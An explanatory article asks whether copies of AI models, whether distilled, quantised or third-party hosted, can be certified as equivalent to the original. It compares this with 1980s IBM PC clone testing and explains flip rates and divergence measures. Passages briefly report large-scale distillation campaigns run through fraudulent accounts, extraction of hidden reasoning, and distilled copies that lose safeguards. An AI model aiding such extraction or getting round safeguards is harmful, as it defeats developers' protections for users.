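# Can an AI model replica be certified as behaving like the original?

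## What does it mean for one model to behave like another?

A replica of an AI model is a copy offered as a substitute for the original. Companies make replicas because the original costs too much to run, its developer keeps it private, or a customer would rather buy from someone else. To show that a replica is good, they often cite its average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. If the original and the replica both score 80%, the seller calls them equivalent.

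Concluding that a replica behaves like the original requires a definition of equivalence. Equivalence is hard to define for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice and so fail to match even itself.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes how a model generates text. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoder then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The whole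 computation repeats for the next token.

With scores *z* and a setting called the temperature, *T*, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a shop uses a model to handle refund requests, and a customer writes in 40 days after buying something. For simplicity, assume the model has only three possible next tokens: "Deny" with a score of 4, "Escalate" with 2 and "Approve" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. If 1,000 customers send that identical request, a model that is working correctly will refuse about 844 of them, send 114 to a human and give 42 a refund.

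Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "Deny" to 98.0%, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 62.9%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes always choosing the most likely token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, also describes this limit.

Real answers are many tokens long, and each token the model draws changes the text from which it computes the next. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. They also point out that small differences can grow when the model works as an agent, where software turns its output into actions. One different token early on may lead to a different database query or a credit to the wrong account.

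A model's behaviour is a collection of probability distributions over answers, one for each possible prompt, and each answer is a draw from one of them. Comparing one answer from each of two models therefore gives little evidence of whether they behave alike, just as rolling two dice once each gives little evidence of whether they have the same odds.

### Three ways to make a replica

The first method is distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI labs routinely do this to their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider can also do it by buying access to a model and saving its answers, but with much less information. A lab distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities. An outsider who gets back only text would see from one refund request that the answer was "Deny", but would not see the 84.4%.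 To estimate the 4.2% chance of "Approve" accurately, the outsider would have to send the same request hundreds of times.

Some of the text is also missing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Claude summarise its internal reasoning instead of showing it raw, partly to make copying harder. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), several labs found ways to extract the raw reasoning anyway.

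Copying of this kind now happens on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it based the attributions on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

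The later figures are bigger. In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. A US government report published that month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The extraction may since have slowed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, cites early evidence that new defences reduced it by around 90 to 99 percent.

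These counts don't measure how closely the students resemble Claude. The campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning because those are the valuable capabilities. If a student learned coding from Claude, we have no reason to expect it to handle refund requests as Claude does.

The second method is compression, which starts from the original's weights. These are the learned numbers that, together with the software that runs them, determine the model's outputs. The most common form of compression is quantisation, which rounds the weights so that they take fewer bits to store and the model needs less memory. Someone who compresses a model can run the original and the copy side by side on any prompt and compare the probabilities at every token. But they have to run the prompts to find out which answers will change, because they can't tell from the rounded numbers.

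The third kind of replica is nominally the original model, run by someone other than its developer. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, and a provider runs them on its own servers and sells access. The provider chooses the chips, serving software, numerical precision and default temperature, and may not know what the developer chose. The customer usually sees only the model's name on the price list and its answers, not these choices.

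### Five claims of sameness

People who call a replica "the same" could be claiming any of five things. From strongest to weakest:

1. The replica has identical weights and runs on identical software.
2. It has the same output distribution as the original on every possible prompt.
3. Its output distribution stays within a stated tolerance of the original's, on a stated population of prompts.
4. It reaches the same verdicts on a list of important cases.
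5. It has the same benchmark average.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar ranking for stolen image classifiers, from exact copies down to copies that only match the original's performance on the task.

**Identical weights and software.** Two models can be equivalent without having identical weights and software. Jagielski and colleagues note that in a common type of network, one can multiply all the numbers feeding into a neuron by a positive constant and divide the numbers coming out of it by the same constant without changing the network's behaviour. Two files of weights can therefore look quite different and compute the same thing.

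Even a model with identical weights and software may behave less consistently than a buyer expects. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates intentional randomness, which comes from sampling, from implementation randomness, which comes from the system running the model and persists at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

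The answers differed because of traffic on the server, which handles requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and this slightly changes the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. Anyone comparing a replica with an original that runs on an ordinary server should therefore first find out how much the original's answers to the same prompt vary.

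When people say that two models behave identically, most probably mean that the models give the same distribution of outputs on every prompt. Nobody can test every prompt, and having both sets of weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Jagielski and colleagues showed that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast on all large cases.

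**Close enough, on stated prompts.** This claim requires the replica's output probabilities to be close to the original's on a stated set of prompts, rather than identical on every prompt. That can be tested, given a measure of distance. A common one is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Say a replica of the refund model gives "Deny" 74.4%, "Escalate" 11.4% and "Approve" 14.2%. These differ from the original's probabilities by 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the total variation is 0.10.

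The replica grants about 142 refunds per 1,000 requests, while the original grants 42. A test that compared only each model's most likely token would still show perfect agreement, because that token is "Deny" for both. Whether 0.10 is tolerable depends on how much the shop loses on each refund, so it can't be decided from statistics alone.

The claim also needs a prompt distribution, which specifies the prompts the result applies to and how often each occurs. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) includes this distribution in a formal definition. A judge sends queries to a hidden model, either the teacher or the student, and tries to identify which one is answering. The two models are indistinguishable only relative to the prompt distribution, the number of queries, the computing budget and the class of judges. For example, a student that passes on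 coding questions might be easy to tell from its teacher on poetry prompts.

**The same verdicts on important cases.** This is a weaker claim than having the same distribution, because it allows differences that don't matter. If a caller who can't prove their identity asks to hear a stored card number, the shop wants a refusal, and dozens of wordings would do equally well.

This claim ranks below closeness on stated prompts because it covers so little, but closeness doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the card-number request makes up one prompt in 100,000. A replica could get it wrong every time and add at most 0.00001 to the average total variation. The ranking is a rough guide to how much each claim covers, and a buyer may well need both claims.

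**Equal benchmark averages**

A benchmark for the shop's model might have ten questions, eight on refund policy and two on account security. Both models run at temperature zero and give repeatable answers.

| | Refund policy (8 questions) | Account security (2 questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 right | 2 right | 80% |
| Replica | 8 right | 0 right | 80% |

The models' average scores are equal, but every other claim fails. The average counts the right answers without recording which questions they came from. The models disagree on four of the ten questions (researchers call these disagreements flips), so their output distributions differ, and their weights or software must differ too. The average total variation over these ten prompts is 0.4, far outside any sensible tolerance. If the shop's list of important cases includes account security, the replica fails there too,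 because it gets all the account security questions wrong.

### "The same as" and "as good as"

A better replica might get all ten questions right. Most shops would be delighted with it, but it wouldn't be equivalent to the original, because it would answer two refund questions differently.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two goals for a copied model, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy gives correct answers, while a faithful copy gives the original's answers, including its mistakes. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) explains that accuracy compares the copy's output with the true answers, while fidelity compares it with the original's output. If the original makes mistakes, no copy can fully achieve both goals.

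The shop may have good reason to want a copy that keeps the mistakes. Its staff may have learned to double-check those two kinds of refund, and other software may correct the errors automatically. An improvement that nobody knows about can disrupt both the checks and the corrections. Tests of the original are also evidence about the replica only to the extent that the two behave alike. A replica that scores higher must differ from the original somewhere, and the score doesn't show where else it might differ.

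### Who needs the answer

A business that replaces one model with another mostly wants the new model to be as good as the old one, at least at first. Where it has built something around the old model's particular behavior, it needs the new model to behave the same way. The useful claim is then that the two models respond similarly to the business's own traffic and give the same verdicts in the few cases that could seriously harm the business. A public benchmark average doesn't establish either, unless the benchmark's questions resemble the business's own.

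A more basic worry for someone who buys access to an open-weight model from a provider is whether the named model is the one answering. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes Chinese grey-market resellers that charge for frontier models but route some requests to cheaper ones. Substitution can also run the other way. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Those customers may have received better answers than they paid for, but their data went to a company they had not chosen, and anyone evaluating Kimi at the time may have been evaluating Claude.

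The standard for similarity is highest when a safety evaluator has tested an original model thoroughly and wants to apply the results to its replicas without repeating the tests. Equal scores on coding or mathematics do almost nothing to justify this, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not transfer when an unauthorised lab distils it. The evaluator needs the original and the replica to make the same decisions about requests that ordinary users rarely send, including some from people working hard to find a wording that gets past the safeguards.

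## How were IBM PC clones tested for compatibility, and what did the tests miss?

Buyers of personal computers in the early 1980s had much the same problem as buyers of AI replicas now. IBM released its Personal Computer (PC) in August 1981 and soon could not make enough of them. Other companies sold machines, known as clones, that they said would run the same programs. In February 1984 The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the IBM PC spawned a mob of look-alikes* reported that IBM had taken about 25% of 1983 retail sales of computers costing $1,000 to $10,000, and that dozens of brands claiming some degree of compatibility had taken another 25%.

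No clone could legally be an exact copy of the IBM PC. IBM had built the PC from chips anyone could buy, but it held the copyright in the BIOS (basic input/output system), the permanently stored routines that start the machine and operate its screen, keyboard and disks. Borrett (1984) wrote in *Your IBM Computer*, a column in an Australian magazine, that a "truly compatible machine would be illegal". IBM threatened Corona, Eagle and Handwell with legal action, and all three settled.

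Compaq instead used a "clean room", in which its engineers wrote a new BIOS from a description of what IBM's did, without copying the code. IBM did not challenge the result in court. According to *Software spotlight*, a hobbyist's history posted on a forum for old software, companies working this way documented the calls that popular programs made and wrote code to handle them. So from the start they were matching the PC on a sample of its uses.

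### Three routes to the screen

A program could reach the PC's hardware at three levels. Suppose it has to put the letter A on the screen.

| Route | What the program does | What another machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| DOS | Asks the operating system to display "A" (interrupt 21) | A version of MS-DOS |
| BIOS | Asks the BIOS to display "A" (interrupt 10) | The same interrupt numbers, functions and replies |
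| Hardware | Writes "A" straight into video memory | Video memory at the same address, laid out the same way |

DOS here means PC-DOS, IBM's version of Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system. An interrupt of this kind is a numbered request. The processor looks up the number in a table and jumps to the routine at the address listed there. The numbers are hexadecimal, so "10" is sixteen. The display circuits read video memory to draw the screen. This memory began at segment B000 on IBM's monochrome card and at B800 on its colour card, with one byte for each character and another for its colour, underlining or blinking.

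IBM asked programmers not to access the hardware directly, but many did because the DOS and BIOS calls they were meant to use were slow and incomplete. Writing directly to video memory could be 5 to 20 times faster than making system calls. DOS could only add text after the last character written, and the BIOS drew graphics one dot at a time. To make the speaker do more than beep, a program had to control the timer chip itself. Publishers also copy-protected their disks by recording them in patterns that ordinary disk calls could not read, so their programs had to operate the floppy disk controller directly.

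Customers rewarded software written specifically for the PC. Context MBA, an integrated business package, came out before the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and did more, but it was designed to be portable between machines, which made it painfully slow on a PC. Lotus wrote 1-2-3 for the PC's processor, with some tricks specific to the machine, and it quickly outsold Context MBA.

As a result, a computer could run MS-DOS and still fail to run the software people wanted. The Tandy 2000 had a faster processor than the PC, sharper graphics and its own version of MS-DOS, but the rest of its hardware was almost entirely different. If a program wrote an "A" to the PC's video memory address on a machine like this, the display circuits never read it. Tandy admitted in 1984 that many PC-DOS programs did not work on the computer. Some of these machines had their own versions of popular programs, such as Lotus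 1-2-3 for the DEC Rainbow and the Zenith Z-100.

### Flight Simulator and Lotus 1-2-3

By 1984, reviewers had settled on a quick test for IBM PC clones. They generally called a machine compatible if it ran both Microsoft Flight Simulator and Lotus 1-2-3.

Flight Simulator was a good choice because it used so much of the machine, as *Software spotlight* describes. Its disk started the computer without DOS, so a clone that could start only from its maker's version of DOS failed immediately. The disk was also copy-protected, which tested whether the clone could read a non-standard layout. The program controlled the colour display chip directly, and on some monitors it exploited a quirk of the video signal to appear to show 16 colours in a mode that officially offered four. It produced engine noises through the timer chip and speaker, and it may also have read the keyboard hardware directly.

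When Compaq's engineers were developing the Compaq Portable, Flight Simulator would not run on it because of what the program's designer, Bruce Artwick, called "a bug in one of Intel's chips". To be compatible, Compaq's computer had to match the PC's faulty behaviour as well as its correct behaviour. The same distinction between accuracy and fidelity applies to copied AI models.

A clone's result on the 1983 version of Flight Simulator is weak evidence of how it would run the 1985 version, but not every source gives the version. The clone maker Columbia Data Products specified version 1.00 in its November 1983 compatibility list. *Software spotlight* gives no release number and calls the program "Flight Simulator II", the name of an edition for other home computers, though it evidently means the PC program. By January 1985, Microsoft was advertising a Flight Simulator for both the PC and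 the PCjr, IBM's cheaper home model, with a choice of three kinds of monitor (PC World, 1985).

Lotus 1-2-3 was less demanding than Flight Simulator, but many people bought a PC specifically to run it. It wrote directly to the screen, and early releases were copy-protected, so in those respects it tested the same things as Flight Simulator. It also needed a lot of memory, which revealed whether a machine's hardware or built-in software took up too much. A reviewer who only loaded 1-2-3 and typed in a few numbers did not test whether it could print or save files that colleagues could open on other machines, both of which an office would need.

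Clone makers knew about these tests and designed their machines to pass them. They also changed their BIOS routines whenever someone found another program that failed. This improved the clones but made the tests less informative. If a maker had spent weeks getting Flight Simulator to work, running it successfully was weaker evidence that other programs would work too.

### What the two programs left out

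**Expansion cards.** The PC had slots for extra circuit boards, which owners used to add memory, modems and hard disks. A clone could run both test programs and still not accept any IBM board. *IBM PC Compatibility* (Data Decisions, 1984), a guide for corporate buyers, put machines from Eagle, Corona, Compaq and Columbia in the best group, which accepted the boards directly. The Hyperion and the Seequa Chameleon needed a special expansion unit. Other machines had only a standard printer port and serial port. Matching slots did not guarantee that a board would fit. IBM moved the slots closer together in its PC/XT, and some boards from other manufacturers were too thick for it.

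Compatibility could work in only one direction. The Eagle 1600 could start from a PC disk and run some PC programs, but its drive packed tracks twice as densely as IBM's and could not reliably write disks for a PC. Data Decisions suggested seven questions for buyers, covering BASIC programs, operating systems, processors, expansion boards, keyboards, graphics and disks. Most were about whether something worked in both directions, such as whether each machine could read the other's disks.

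Early Columbia 1600s had an odd-sized printer socket, and the Eagle 1600's printer card was incompatible with IBM's. Testing the machines with Flight Simulator would not have revealed either fault.

The PC's processor ran at 4.77 megahertz, and some programs relied on that speed for timing. A faster clone could run Lotus 1-2-3 well and still break these programs. Some makers added a switch that slowed the machine down.

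### Ninety small programs

Award Software, which wrote BIOS code for clone makers, took a more systematic approach. Robert Stillman, one of its executives, described it in *Testing for IBM PC Compatibility*, an article in a PC guide that McGraw-Hill published in autumn 1984. Award had written 50 programs, called PCTEST, to test the hardware and BIOS, and 40, called DOSTEST, to test DOS. Both sets used the IBM PC as their reference and reported error values that differed from the IBM PC's. They were meant to locate incompatibilities as well as detect them.

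The test programs checked the documented interface piece by piece. They confirmed that the right chips responded at the right addresses, called the BIOS functions and tried all the documented DOS calls. One program displayed each of the PC's 256 characters in five colour settings and four combinations of brightness and blinking, and a person had to check the resulting 5,120 cases by eye.

These tests found faults that a reviewer running two popular programs could easily have missed. The main problem was copy protection. Some makers had fitted higher-capacity disk drives, whose timings and responses differed from IBM's, so protected programs would not run. Some clones also reported different disk error codes, which certain protection schemes checked. All the machines that Stillman judged compatible returned the right code for each key, but some misreported whether a shift key was down until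 their makers fixed the fault.

Stillman named seven makers whose machines had "an exceptional degree" of compatibility: Columbia, Compaq, Corona, Eagle, Mitsubishi, Stearns and Seequa. He gave no scores for individual machines. Award had a commercial interest, since it had developed the tests partly to validate its own BIOS code and offered them to manufacturers.

The programs also didn't test the internal bus (the wiring that carries data to the expansion slots) or its timings. Seequa could therefore be on Stillman's list even though, according to Data Decisions, its Chameleon needed an extra unit to take IBM boards. Stillman suggested testing the bus and its timings by plugging in commercial boards, or by recording the electrical signals and comparing them with a PC's.

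In January 1984 Columbia University, which had no connection with the computer maker, reported different results for a real program, its Kermit software for transferring files between computers. The PC version ran unchanged on the Compaq and Columbia clones but not on those from Eagle or Seequa. Stillman's article appeared months later and may cover different or improved models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But a general verdict of "compatible" would have misled anyone who wanted to run Kermit on an Eagle or Seequa that January.

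Published results also depended on which manufacturers took part. When *PC Magazine* asked 31 manufacturers for machines to review in April 1984, 14 declined. Their machines were probably less compatible than the ones submitted. If so, the review made the average clone look more compatible than it was.

Columbia Data Products, by contrast, advertised its results. Its flyer, reproduced in *Top 500 software packages for the Columbia Data Products 1600, Nov 1983*, lists over 500 packages, many with version numbers. Lotus 1-2-3 appears twice, as versions 1.001 and 1A. The list is much better evidence than the word "compatible" on a box, because a buyer could look up the exact program. But it includes no failures or criteria for passing, and more than 20 entries are demonstration versions.

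*Columbia MPC & VP* (Data Decisions, 1984) rated the same computers among the most compatible on the market and counted over 600 software packages that ran on them. It still warned that there was "no guarantee" a customer's own software would run, and advised testing it.

### How compatible is compatible?

Since no clone matched the PC in everything, people tried to grade them. Future Computing, a market research firm, used four levels, which The Christian Science Monitor set out in 1984:

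- **Operationally compatible** machines ran nearly all software labelled for the IBM PC straight out of the box. Their keyboards and screens were very similar to the PC's, and they might accept its expansion boards.
- **Functionally compatible** machines could read PC disks but could not use PC boards or run every important program. Their screens and keyboards differed from IBM's. Their makers were big enough to get the leading programs rewritten for them.
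- **Data compatible** machines could not run all the major programs, but they could exchange information with a PC by reading and writing its disks.
- **MS-DOS compatible** machines used the same operating system but could neither read PC disks nor run software labelled for the PC.

In an earlier version of the scale, from May 1983, Future Computing called the bottom level "incompatible". It also ranked machines within the top level, with Columbia and Compaq best, then Corona, then Eagle.

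Ron Ward of Future Computing called machines "press-release compatible" when their makers exaggerated their compatibility. He called another group "fickle" because they used some different parts and compensated with special software, which made it nearly impossible to predict which programs would run correctly without trying them. The example was the Hyperion, a Canadian portable that the newspaper wrongly attributed to Compaq. It belonged to the top level of compatibility, but its owners could not rely on that label to know whether a new program would run correctly.

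Borrett, who had founded a PC user group in Melbourne and also sold PC products by mail order, divided compatibility more finely:

| Level | What the machine must share with the PC | Machines he said failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Media | Reads and writes PC disk formats | NEC APC, DEC Rainbow 100, Dot, HP-150, Sirius |
| 2. Processor | Uses an Intel 8088 or a close relative | Apple Lisa, Olivetti M20, DEC Professional 350 |
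| 3. Operating system | Runs MS-DOS or PC-DOS | Machines offering only CP/M, UNIX or another system |
| 4. Component | Takes the PC's add-on boards | Wang PC, Zenith Z-100, TI Professional |
| 5. Character set and keyboard | Displays the same 256 characters and has the same keys | None named |
| 6. Video | Uses the same video interface and memory addresses | None named |
| 7. System | Has everything at the same addresses, including the routines in the BIOS and built-in BASIC | None named; passing would "incur the wrath of IBM" |

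He thought most successful clones reached level 3, while Compaq, Columbia, Corona, Hyperion, Eagle and Seequa had models that went higher.

On both scales, a machine could fail a lower level and still meet the requirements of a higher one. The DEC Rainbow had an 8088 processor and could run MS-DOS, so it met the requirements for levels 2 and 3 while failing level 1. Borrett placed the Hyperion above level 3, although Data Decisions reported that it could not take IBM boards without an expansion unit. A single grade hides these gaps, just as a benchmark average hides which questions a model got wrong. Borrett advised starting with the software, boards and peripherals you need and working out what they require.

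### When IBM failed the test

Taken one by one, the machines look less tidy than the grades:

| Machine | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Compaq Portable | PC-DOS, IBM boards, most programs that used the hardware directly | IBM's built-in BASIC was missing; IBM's diagnostic software did not work |
| Columbia 1600 | PC-DOS, IBM boards, the 500 listed packages | Built-in BASIC was missing; early printer sockets were an odd size |
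| Eagle 1600 | PC-DOS, some programs that wrote directly to the screen | Printer and serial cards, some boards, writing PC disks reliably |
| Hyperion | Much PC software | Unpredictable with untried programs; needed an expansion unit for IBM boards |
| Tandy 2000 | Programs adapted for it or using only DOS calls | PC-DOS itself, and most programs that used the hardware directly |
| IBM PCjr | PC-DOS, built-in BASIC | Standard expansion boards; programs needing more memory or the chip it lacked |
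| IBM AT | Most PC software | Flight Simulator, in the version *Software spotlight* describes |

The last two were IBM's own. To save money on the PCjr, IBM left out a chip that moved data without using the processor, and made the display share the main memory, which slowed programs down. The basic machine could hold only 128 kilobytes of memory internally, so Lotus had to put 1-2-3 on a cartridge to make it fit.

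IBM's AT, the more powerful successor to the PC released in 1984, failed on Flight Simulator, so a reviewer using that program as the test would have had to call the AT incompatible with the PC. Flight Simulator let divisions by zero happen and relied on the processor to catch them. After such an error, the PC's 8088 continues with the next instruction. The AT's 80286 returns to the instruction that failed, so a program that doesn't correct the numbers divides by zero repeatedly.

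IBM's software changed too. Some programs written for PC-DOS 1.1 would not run under version 2.0 without modification, and IBM published a list of them. Data Decisions described clone makers as shooting at a moving target, and wanted them to say which PC model and which version of DOS they claimed to match.

The oddest test was XenoCopy, a program that copied files between different computers' disk formats. Fred Cisin, who wrote it, later recalled that *PC World* compared clones in 1983 or 1984 by checking which software ran on them. Its test programs included XenoCopy 1.00, which he had deliberately written to run only on a genuine IBM PC. The magazine called it "the acid test" of compatibility. By then he was selling versions that ran on any machine with a few compatible BIOS functions and its text screen memory at one of IBM's two addresses.

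The magazine reported its results as a test of compatibility, but it had tested whether a machine was an IBM PC. A clone could have done everything the PC did for its owner and still failed version 1.00. Cisin then started writing a deliberate compatibility test, "XenoPhobe: The Acid Test", but never finished it for sale. It would have combined useful checks, such as whether programs could write directly to the screen, with checks for IBM's own text in the BIOS. A clone that passed the second kind might have infringed IBM's copyright.

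The question of compatibility mostly disappeared as clones improved and software replaced IBM's machine as the standard. According to *IBM Compatibles* (Ferrell, 1987), "PC" had by then come to mean a computer that could run MS-DOS programs.

### Why the tests worked as well as they did

These tests were useful despite their gaps, and the clones that did well on them mostly ran people's software. Three features of the PC made this possible, and language models only partly share them.

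The PC had a finite list of parts to check. Stillman fit its main chips, their addresses and its BIOS interrupts in two short tables, and 90 programs could cover most of what the manuals described. Programs could combine the calls in endless ways, so buyers still had to try their own software, but the testers knew what the calls were. A language model accepts any text, and no manual lists the prompts that lead to different behaviour.

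Clones also used the same off-the-shelf chips as the IBM PC, so a tester did not need to check whether a clone with an Intel 8088 could add. The closest AI equivalent is a replica that runs the original's published weights. The tool Moonshot released for checking companies that host its Kimi models is a modern counterpart of PCTEST. A compressed replica keeps the original's design but changes its weights. A model distilled from the original may share no parts with it, so a tester can't assume that anything carries over.

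Most failures on a clone were easy to see because the machine froze, the screen stayed blank or the program did not start. The exceptions were among the most troublesome faults because nobody noticed them at the time. For example, a disk could seem fine until someone took it to another computer. With language models, failures usually go unnoticed in this way. If a replica approves a refund that the original would almost certainly have denied, its reply is still polite and fluent, and the shop finds out only if somebody checks what the original would have done.

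## How much can two models differ while scoring the same?

A replica's individual mistakes are hard to notice, so buyers tend to rely on its benchmark score. A matching score limits how much the replica can differ from the original, but only very loosely.

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions and each scores 80%. Their answers might break down like this:

| | Replica right | Replica wrong | Total |
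|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The replica gets 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 60 right that the original got wrong. These 120 flips make up 12% of the benchmark. The score stays the same because the gains and losses cancel out, but the flip rate counts both.

Two models with the same score have the highest flip rate when they never miss the same question. If each model misses 200 of 1,000 questions, at most 400 can flip, or 40%. For any accuracy *a* of at least one half, the maximum flip rate is 2(1 − *a*), which falls from 100% when both models score 50% to 10% when both score 95%.

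A reasonable replica would not come near the ceiling, because it would have to correctly answer nearly every question the original gets wrong. A more useful baseline is two models with accuracy *a* whose errors are unrelated. The chance that the original is right and the replica wrong is then *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the expected flip rate is 2*a*(1 − *a*), or 32% at 80% accuracy. A replica with 12% flips has kept much of the original's pattern of mistakes, but its answers still differ substantially from the original's.

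Even the flip rate misses some changes. If a customer should get a refund, but the original denies the request and the replica escalates it, both are wrong, so the question doesn't count as a flip.

### Flips in compressed models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six quantisation schemes and compared each copy with its 16-bit original on seven tasks. Accuracy mostly stayed within about two percentage points of the original's, while flips reached 13.6%.

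That maximum is not the best example of hidden disagreement, because accuracy in the same test fell by 2.36 points, enough for a careful buyer to notice. Other results from the paper make the point better:

| Model | Task | Compression | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | MMLU (exam questions) | 8-bit weights only | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| Yi 6B chat | MMLU | 8-bit weights and activations | 0.00 | 3.6% |
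| Llama 2 7B chat | PIQA (everyday physics) | 4-bit | 0.00 | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | MMLU | 4-bit weights only | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Cohere's Command R+ | GSM8K (school maths problems) | 8-bit weights and activations | 0.00 | 12.4% |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs. The flip rates of the five copies differ by a factor of more than 40, even though the copies look about equally faithful from the accuracy column alone.

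Removing parts of a model also causes flips, as quantisation does. When Dutta and colleagues deleted whole layers of a Llama 2 model, or set a growing share of its weights to zero, flips rose steadily from the start while accuracy barely moved. Exact ties in score are not rare either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons and found 145 with identical accuracy. In half of those 145, more than 7% of questions had flipped.

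### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It isn't obvious why a model should gain almost as many right answers as it loses when its weights are rounded. Random changes to its answers would tend to cause more losses than gains, because the original usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Also, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of making it right.

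Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options, which they call the top margin. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly. If the refund model gives "Deny" 84% and "Escalate" 11%, a small shift won't change its answer. If it gives them 48% and 47%, almost any shift might. So the answers that change are mostly those with small top margins.

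Models also tend to have smaller gaps when they are wrong. On MMLU, the average gap for Llama 2 70B chat was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. As a result, compressing the model to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

Scaled to 1,000 questions, these results mean that the original gets roughly 632 right and 368 wrong. Compression makes 32 of the right answers wrong and changes 49 of the wrong ones. About half of those 49 become right, more than the one in three expected by chance, because the correct option was often already a close second. The copy therefore loses 32 correct answers and gains about 24, so its score falls by only about 0.8 points even though about 81 of its answers have changed.

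The number of right answers a replica loses doesn't have to equal the number of wrong answers it corrects. In the opening example, where the scores match, the replica would have to lose 7.5% of the original's right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Heavier compression usually loses more right answers than it corrects wrong ones, which lowers the score.

### From probabilities to changed answers

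Counting flips requires questions with right answers, but most of what people ask a model has no single right answer, so developers of compressed models often report a distance between the two models' probabilities, usually KL divergence. To use this number, a buyer needs to know how many changed answers it implies.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text. In most of them the original first wrote an answer. The original and the copy then both read that text, one token at a time, and at each position gave probabilities for the next token. Because both models always saw the same preceding words, an early disagreement could not affect later comparisons. At each position, Felicio recorded three quantities and then averaged them over the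 text:

- Whether the most likely token changed. The average is the share of positions where the two models would choose different tokens at temperature zero. Felicio calls this the flip rate, though unlike Dutta and colleagues' flips it takes no account of which token is correct.
- Total variation, or half the summed differences in probability.
- KL divergence, which is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the original's probability for a token, *q* is the copy's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

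The replica approves 14.2% of refund requests and the original approves 4.2%, so the total variation is 0.10 and the KL divergence is 0.055.

Total variation, averaged over many positions, closely tracked the share of positions where the most likely token changed. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average total variation is 0.04, the most likely token probably changes at about 4% of positions.

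KL divergence is harder to interpret because the share of changed tokens grows with its square root, so four times the KL divergence means about twice as many changed tokens. If a model gives two options 50% each and a copy gives them 51% and 49%, the total variation is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.0002. If the copy moves twice as far, to 52% and 48%, the total variation doubles to 0.02 but the KL divergence quadruples to about 0.0008. KL divergence is at its minimum when the models are identical, so for small shifts it grows with the square of the shift. The gap between the top two tokens changes in direct proportion to the shift, and so does the number of tokens that swap places.

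To estimate the share of top tokens that change, one multiplies the square root of the KL divergence by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. A reported KL divergence of 0.04 could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of the top tokens change.

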